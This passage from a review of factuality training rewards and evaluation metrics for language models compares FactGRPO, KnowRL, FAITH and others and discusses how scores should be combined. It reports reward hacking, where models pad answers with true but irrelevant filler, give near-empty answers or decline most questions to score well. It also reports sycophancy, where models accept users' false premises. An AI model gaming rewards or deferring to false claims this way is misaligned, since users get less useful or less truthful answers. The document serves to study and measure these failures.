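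Answer A has five supported claims out of six, so its first term is 5/7, or 0.71. Answer B's is 1/2, or 0.50. If the judge preferred B to the original model's answer and did not prefer A, B would still score lower, at 0.60 compared with A's 0.71. Adding ten supported filler claims about asthma would raise A's first term to 15/17, or 0.88.

An answer that only admits ignorance makes no claims and earns at most 0.1. In an early run of the later reproduction, a model trained without the relevance term was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term.

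### What the reward's designers found

The designers had seen this kind of answer when they asked an early model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They also point out that a model could score very well on both precision and detail by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with different parts of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

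| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It had added general statements that were true but less relevant. A developer who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would probably have chosen this model over the one with a 54.4% win rate.

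The paper's main claims are that, with the relevance term and no detail term, precision rose by 23.1 percentage points and supported claims by 23%, without a fall in the win rate. The researchers used different checkers and judges for training and evaluation, which reduces the chance that the model had only learned one checker's quirks. They acknowledge that some of this risk remains and that no people checked the results.

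### Five methods on one model

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, is the first independent reproduction of FactGRPO and four other training methods:

- FLAME ranks the model's own answers by factual precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.
- FactAlign labels answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 exceeds a threshold set at the model's own average.
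- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error, with further rewards for format and for facts in the model's reasoning.
- FactGRPO uses the reward described above.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, puts that estimate in the prompt and sets a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on it.

The researchers applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four datasets. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain short-answer questions, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. The other two require biographies and long answers to factual requests (Alpaca-Fact), which VeriScore checked against web search results.

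| Method | SimpleQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 41.6% | 0.351 | 0.618 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 0.338 | 0.621 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 0.343 | 0.598 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 0.281 | 0.582 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 0.342 | 0.624 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.374 | 0.101 |

None of the figures in the table is significantly better than the original model's. FactGRPO's higher SimpleQA accuracy came from guessing more. It declined 41% of the questions, compared with 81% for the original model, and its wrong answers rose from about 15% of all questions to 53%.

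FAITH had the highest biography precision because it wrote almost nothing. Its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, compared with 274 words and 12 supported claims for the original model. Its F1@K was the lowest, at about 0.04. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers made no claims, and the researchers gave those a precision of zero. Leaving them out would have raised its precision from 0.101 to 0.781.

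This is a clear failure of precision as a measure, but the reward probably didn't cause it. Before reward training, FAITH trains the model on very short example answers, and its biographies had already shrunk to three words by the end of that stage. The large losses on TruthfulQA for FactGRPO and FAITH had also appeared by then. For every method whose stages the researchers could separate, reward training changed long-answer precision and F1@K by less than three points.

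### Filler claims

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, and 36% of its biographies contained at least one. The researchers conclude that a model can hack the reward by making true but irrelevant statements.

The formula supports that conclusion, but the biographies don't show that training made the problem worse. Every method that wrote at length produced filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range, with 36%. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by an average of 1.4 for the original model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training, so there was little sign that the model had learned to exploit it. The designers' own tests are better evidence that training can produce filler, because precision rose in those tests as the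 win rate fell.

### How the measurement affects the result

The researchers found that choices in the evaluation moved the scores more than any training method did.

For every method that gave long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. After filtering, FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies was slightly but significantly higher than the original model's (0.342 vs. 0.325). FAITH's filtered precision on biographies was also significantly higher than the original model's, but only because its answers were so short.

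Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. The change also moved FLAME and FactGRPO from below the original model in the ranking to above it.

F1@K scores depend on the target *K*. The researchers calculated F1@K for the same set of answers using five values of *K*, each the median from a different group of models they had scored. The original model's biographies scored 0.442 at *K* = 5 and 0.331 at *K* = 29. FactGRPO's small lead after filtering was significant at *K* = 20 but not at *K* = 23.

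Two runs of the claim extractor with the same settings produced the same list of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Up to a third of the labels changed when a different model graded the TruthfulQA answers, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.

Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its precision is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If these rates held for the original model's biographies, their precision would be about 0.57 instead of 0.351:

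0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

This estimate is rough because the rates exclude claims on which the two people disagreed, and they disagreed on 22% of the claims they both judged for web support. In the same audit, the relevance filter was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so irrelevant claims probably have a smaller effect than the drops above suggest.

A checker that often rejects true claims is also a flawed reward. Training on it could push a model towards facts that are easy to find online, even when a less well-documented fact would answer the question better.

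### How far the reproduction counts against the methods

The researchers also tried to repeat each method's published results in its original setup. The table gives some of the comparisons.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1@100 gain after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
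| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH without its retrieval step, average precision gain | +1.2 | +0.3 |

No method's published results were reproduced in full, but the tests were often smaller or incomplete. The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The researchers say that this run tests the effect of a tenth of the training, not the method. FactAlign's retraining left out some of the original data, although the originally released model beat the model it was trained from by 2.7 points.

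In the shared comparison, the researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter model once with each method, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. A larger model or longer training might give different results. They contacted all five teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released code or data, but only the FAITH team had replied when the researchers wrote their paper. It supplied missing data for the retrieval step and confirmed that it had lost one of the configuration files.

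The same original model also scored differently in the two evaluations of FactGRPO, with a biography precision of 25.9% in one and 35.8% in the other. That gap is nearly half as large as the published gain, so comparing only the final scores would be misleading.

*KnowRL* (2026) reports a 20.3% reduction in the rate of incorrect SimpleQA answers. The result reproduced, but the score does not show that the model mostly stopped answering. In the reproduction, the released model declined 93% of 500 questions, up from 10% before training. Wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33, which benefits anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer. Correct answers fell from 9 to 2, but attempts fell from about 449 to 35, so accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled.

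### Stronger evidence that training works

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that reward training can greatly improve precision. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, they trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and measured the share of biography claims that were unsupported.

| Reward | Unsupported biography claims | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2% | 54.7 |
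| LLM judge of overall quality | 80.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 45.8% | 53.9 |

Training on VeriScore cut unsupported claims by about 25 points, even though a different checker did the final scoring. But it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that models could exploit VeriScore by stating irrelevant facts or making claims too general to be wrong.

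An all-or-nothing reward gives an answer 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Extra facts can't make up for an error, so filler doesn't raise the reward. A model trained with this reward made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

If the penalty for drifting from the original model is too small, a model trained on this reward learns to give short, uninformative answers that contain nothing to contradict. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports this as a common failure in its experiments, along with a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy. The all-or-nothing reward would not correct Answer A either. The asthma source doesn't contradict the claim that the drug works for children, so A and B would both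 earn 1.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead subtracts a fixed penalty, *ε*, for every claim. A correct claim scores 1 − *ε* and a wrong one scores −*ε*, so making a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is greater than *ε*. Without the penalty, wrong claims would not lower the score, and the model could gain by making as many claims as possible. An answer that falls below a set threshold for relevance scores −1 overall, however many facts it contains.

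This should stop a model from answering a question about Leon Wildes with a long account of immigration law. It does less to prevent filler in an answer that passes the threshold, because the model is still rewarded for every true claim. If *ε* is 0.2, both asthma answers pass, and the checker marks A's claim about children as wrong, Answer A gets a reward of 3.8 and Answer B gets 0.8.

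## Whether one number can be enough

Most of the scores described so far cover at most one property. The Brier score, for example, measures only certainty. To cover all four properties with one number, an evaluator has to score each property and then combine the scores, much as F1 combines precision and recall.

Supporters of a single figure argue that anyone choosing between systems needs a ranking, that a published formula is more open than a judgement made without stated reasons, and that separate scores often rise and fall together, so adding them up loses little. Critics reply that a total lets strength in one property offset failure in another, that the ranking depends on the weights, and that a developer can't tell from the number what to repair.

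### Several ways to combine the same marks

Suppose a rater marks the two asthma answers out of 10 on each property (the marks here are invented). This rater likes detail, so Answer A gets high marks for its account of the trial, and Answer B loses marks for being brief and for giving no link after "not known". The rater does notice that A applies results from a trial in adults to a child.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
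|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 9 | 6 |
| Certainty | 8 | 6 |
| Coherence | 9 | 7 |
| Applicability | 2 | 8 |
| **Mean** | 7.0 | 6.75 |
| **Harmonic mean** | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| **Minimum** | 2 | 6 |
| **At least 5 on each property** | Fail | Pass |

The mean favours A, although A gives the parent medical advice that no evidence supports. The mean is a compensating rule, so high marks on some properties can make up for a low mark on another. An answer with three 10s and a 0 would average 7.5 and beat both. The result also depends on the weights. B would lead if applicability counted for more than 28% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three properties sharing the rest equally.

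A stricter rater would also lower A's marks for certainty and coherence, and then even the mean would favour B. But raters and LLM judges are often generous to detailed and confident answers, as an earlier section showed, so an evaluator can't count on strict marks.

Under both the minimum and the pass mark, a high mark cannot make up for a low one, and both rules favour B. The harmonic mean is a compromise that lowers the overall score when the marks are uneven.

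The minimum discards a lot of information. An answer with a 6 on every property ties with one that has a 6 and three 10s, and a developer who improves anything except the weakest property sees no change. The minimum is also more sensitive to measurement errors than the mean. Suppose an answer deserves 7 on all four properties, but the checker for one of them is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 points too low. The mean is 7.75 or 6.25, which averages to the correct 7. The minimum is 7 or 4, which averages 5.5, because only the downward error changes it.

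A pass mark also guards against one very low mark, and small errors matter only near the threshold. However, it can't rank the answers that pass. An evaluator who needs a ranking can apply the pass mark first and then compare the remaining answers by their mean marks.

### The same rules on a public leaderboard

The FACTS Leaderboard's headline score is the plain average of its four tests. The tests cover different kinds of task, not the four properties, but combining them raises the same problems. The table shows some of the December 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues, with the minimum added.

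| Model | Documents | Images | Memory | Search | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 46.9 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 | 30.6 |

OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have almost the same mean, but o3 is far better at recalling facts and Claude is far better at keeping to a supplied document. Doubling the weight of the documents test would put Claude ahead by 53.4 to 48.8, while doubling the weight of the memory test would put o3 ahead by 53.0 to 47.1. A law firm that wants contract summaries and a company building a quiz game should probably choose different models.

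Other comparisons hardly depend on the weights. Gemini 3 Pro beat 11 of the other 14 models on all four tests, so it ranks above those 11 whatever the weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro would overtake it only if the documents test counted for more than two thirds of the total, with the other three tests sharing the rest equally. The premise that a choice needs a ranking is therefore only partly true, because a buyer looking for the best system for a purpose can often rule out most of the candidates without combining test scores.

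The premise about openness is stronger, but it depends on publishing the component results as well as the formula. Readers can test other weights here because the table gives all four results. If it gave only 52.0 and 51.3, readers would still have the formula but couldn't check whether the ranking suited their needs.

Ranking the models by their lowest score would put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, 0.8 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Both models scored lowest on the images test, where each score has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so that lead is well within the margin of error. The margin on each model's mean is only about 1.2 points if the errors in the four tests are independent. The minimum also wouldn't reflect Gemini 3 Pro's 20-point lead on search. And a 46 on images would count the same as a 46 on search, although images may be the harder test.

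In its images test, FACTS counts an answer as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing, so doing well on one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but said the artist's signature was white instead of black. It failed, as did an answer that put a butterfly in the wrong genus.

This strict total also needs to be reported with its parts. On images, Grok 4 scored 25.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 41.8%. They covered the essential facts about equally often, in 57.8% and 58.3% of answers, but only 32.0% of Grok 4's answers were free of contradictions, compared with 65.0% of GPT-5.1's. Grok 4's developers would need these separate scores to see that the model's main problem was false statements.

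### Whether separate scores rise and fall together

Combining scores into a total loses information when the scores don't always move together. In the FACTS results for all 15 models, the correlations between pairs of tests range from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even at the highest correlation, more than 70% of the variation in one test is unexplained by the other.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared matched versions of systems that search for documents before answering, and found that the quality of the retrieved documents was essentially unrelated to how faithfully the answers followed them. A developer who chose a version by its retrieval score alone could end up with poorly grounded answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that better retrieval did not always bring better answers,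 and suggests that extra evidence may make the right passage harder to use.

Some scores do correlate strongly. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), reports a correlation of 0.71 between two Ragas scores, one for faithfulness and one for relevance. But a high correlation can also mean that neither score isolates what its name describes, a problem shown by Guo's experiment, described below.

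### Screening answers before scoring them

The documents test in FACTS began as a separate benchmark, FACTS Grounding. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop models from scoring well by saying very little. For example, a model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports that sentence, but the reply gives no reasons.

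The benchmark therefore works in two steps. LLM judges first decide whether an answer adequately addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports all its claims. An answer that passes this step counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

In the first version, this screening lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.6% to 83.6%.

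The screen was lenient, because it rejected an answer only if all three judges did. The published error rates imply that, in a test with 450 answers, the judges individually missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate ones. Requiring all three to agree would therefore have caught at most 19%, and the inadequate answers it missed could still earn credit for being grounded. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule so that the benchmark would mainly measure grounding and remove only the worst answers.

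Version 2, which supplies the documents score in the table above, keeps the same requests and two steps but uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues tested how well these judges assess grounding, using 320 answers that people had rated. The reported figures imply that Gemini caught 49% of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 caught 68%. Even if the rule is strict, such judges will still pass many answers that should fail.

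The rule favours the better answer on the asthma question. Answer A fails because the source doesn't support its claim about children. Answer B passes if the judges accept that the source justifies "only in adults" and "not known". But the benchmark has no separate test for certainty or coherence, and an answer that also mentioned the 18% fall in adults would score no higher than B.

### A profile of four kinds of claim

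Another option is to report the parts separately. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a short brief of computed figures about the streets around a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, then asked three questions about each place. The study tested 16 configurations of fairly small open models, ten times on each place, and sorted every claim by its source and whether it was right. The examples are from an invented answer about Paris.

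| Type of claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief-true | Correct use of the brief | There are 8,440 residents |
| Brief-false | Misreading of the brief | There are over 90 restaurants (the brief lists 79) |
| Recall | Acceptable outside knowledge | The area is in the Marais |
| Hallucination | False or unsupported outside material | There are three metro stations nearby |

A single accuracy score would count the restaurant and metro station errors as the same kind of error. But a developer would want to know that the model misread a number it was given in one case and made up a number in the other.

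Perez reports resistance to false premises as a separate score because accuracy in reading the brief doesn't predict it. The third question about each place contained a false premise. In the Chicago question, for example, the user praised the easy walk to supermarkets, although the brief listed none. Llama-3.1-8B correctly reported no supermarkets in its first two answers, then accepted the user's claim in eight of ten tries. Gemma-3-12B also read the Chicago brief accurately, but in six of ten tries it apologised for a mistake it hadn't made. Over the three cities, Gemma-3-12B scored 4 out of 30 for resisting false premises, while the newer Gemma-4-12B scored about 23.

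A profile can still mislead a developer about the cause of an error, because the same weakness, giving in to the user, can appear under different labels. Models that accepted the false premise in Chicago had to introduce supermarkets from outside the brief, so their errors counted as hallucinations. In Hanoi, the false premise was that hardly anyone lived in a busy commercial district. Models that agreed often called the brief's figure of 7,131 residents low, which counted as misreading.

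Finer categories are also harder to apply. A person and an LLM judge, Claude Fable 5.1, independently labelled 2,203 claims. They agreed on 85.0% when using four types, and on 91.6% when the types were merged into acceptable claims and errors. Some of that rise is automatic, because two categories leave less room for disagreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose only from 0.685 to 0.74. But the overall error rates that the person and the judge assigned to the 16 configurations had a rank correlation of 0.96. This is a good argument for reporting a total, since evaluators may agree on how often a model is wrong while disagreeing about the kind of error.

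The study covers three places and small models that Perez had compressed to run on one graphics card, so its results may not hold for larger systems.

### The construct conflation argument

Guo argues that one number can never be enough to diagnose a system with several stages, such as one that retrieves documents and then writes an answer from them. "Construct conflation" means measuring several different things with one score.

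The argument represents the quality of each of *k* stages as a number from 0 to 1:

*z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ)

A score *M* turns this list into one number. Guo calls the score diagnostically complete if two systems with the same score must have the same quality at every stage:

*M*(*z*) = *M*(*z*′) implies *z*ᵢ = *z*′ᵢ for every stage *i*

The theorem shows that no single continuous score can identify the quality of every stage when there are two or more stages. A score is continuous if small changes in quality never make it jump. With two stages, every possible system is a point in a square, with retrieval quality along one side and writing quality along the other. Points with the same score form contour lines, like places at the same height on a map, and we can't tell from the score where on its line a system lies. If *M* is the mean, a score of 0.7 could come from qualities of 0.9 and 0.5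 or of 0.5 and 0.9. With *k* stages, each contour has *k* − 1 dimensions, and it takes at least *k* scores to identify a single point.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Every combination of qualities is possible.** If retrieval and writing always improved in step, the possible systems would lie along one line, and a single number could identify both qualities.
- **The score is continuous.** Otherwise a program could interleave the digits of two marks, so that 0.83 and 0.47 became 0.8437, and anyone could recover both. Guo replies that scores that jump after tiny changes are useless in practice.
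- **The *k* scores are independent.** This means that they respond to the stages in different ways. They can still be correlated across real systems. Guo separately recommends keeping correlations below 0.5, but the theorem doesn't require it.

The thesis also says that *k* independent scores are enough, but the proof shows only that they can separate combinations of qualities that are close together. Two very different combinations could still match on all *k* scores. The safer conclusion is that at least *k* scores are needed.

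The theorem rules out using one number to diagnose a system, but it doesn't rule out using one to choose between systems. A buyer can rank systems by any total score without recovering the quality of each stage. Guo accepts this and gives the rule "accept if RAGAS > 0.8" as a valid way to decide whether to release a system. If a system scores 0.7, the rule rejects it, but the engineer doesn't know what to fix. The theorem also doesn't show that the ranking is a good one, which depends on the weights.

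The same reasoning applies to the four properties of a claim, although they are not stages, if they can vary independently. The parent's answer could then have any combination of good or bad grounding, certainty, coherence and applicability, so identifying all four would take at least four scores.

### Whether separate scores help people repair a system

More scores help only if they respond to different faults. Guo tested this on 500 questions by replacing either the best retrieved document with a worse one or the model that wrote the answers with a weaker one.

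| Score | Neither change | Weaker writer | Worse retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ARES context relevance | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The Ragas score is meant to measure how faithfully an answer follows its documents, but it fell about as much when only the retrieval got worse as when a weaker model wrote the answer. An engineer who saw the score drop couldn't tell which stage was responsible. The ARES score barely changed with the weaker model, so a large drop in that score suggests a retrieval problem.

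Other toolkits separate the causes of errors within the answer. *RAGChecker* (2024) reports overall precision and recall, then divides wrong claims into those that appear in the retrieved text and those that don't. Two systems could each get 30% of their claims wrong, one by repeating errors from its sources and the other by inventing them. The first needs better sources or a way to reject bad ones, and the second needs a model that keeps to its sources. *RAGXplain* (2025) interprets its scores together. For example, if the retrieved text is relevant but the answer doesn't follow it, the fault is probably in the writing stage.

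Guo also tested whether people could use such scores. In the test, 24 practitioners examined reports on a system with two deliberate faults: outdated documents and unfaithful answers. Only 12.5% found both faults using Ragas scores, compared with 87.5% using scores matched to the stages. The practitioners saw the Ragas scores first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A second study avoided this problem by giving each person only one kind of report. Nine of the 11 people with stage-by-stage scores found both faults, compared with 3 of the 11 with Ragas scores and 4 of the 10 with no scores. The groups are too small to show that Ragas scores were worse than no scores, but the difference between the two kinds of score was statistically significant. Both studies asked people to find faults in a system, so they don't show whether separate scores would also help someone choose between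 two systems.
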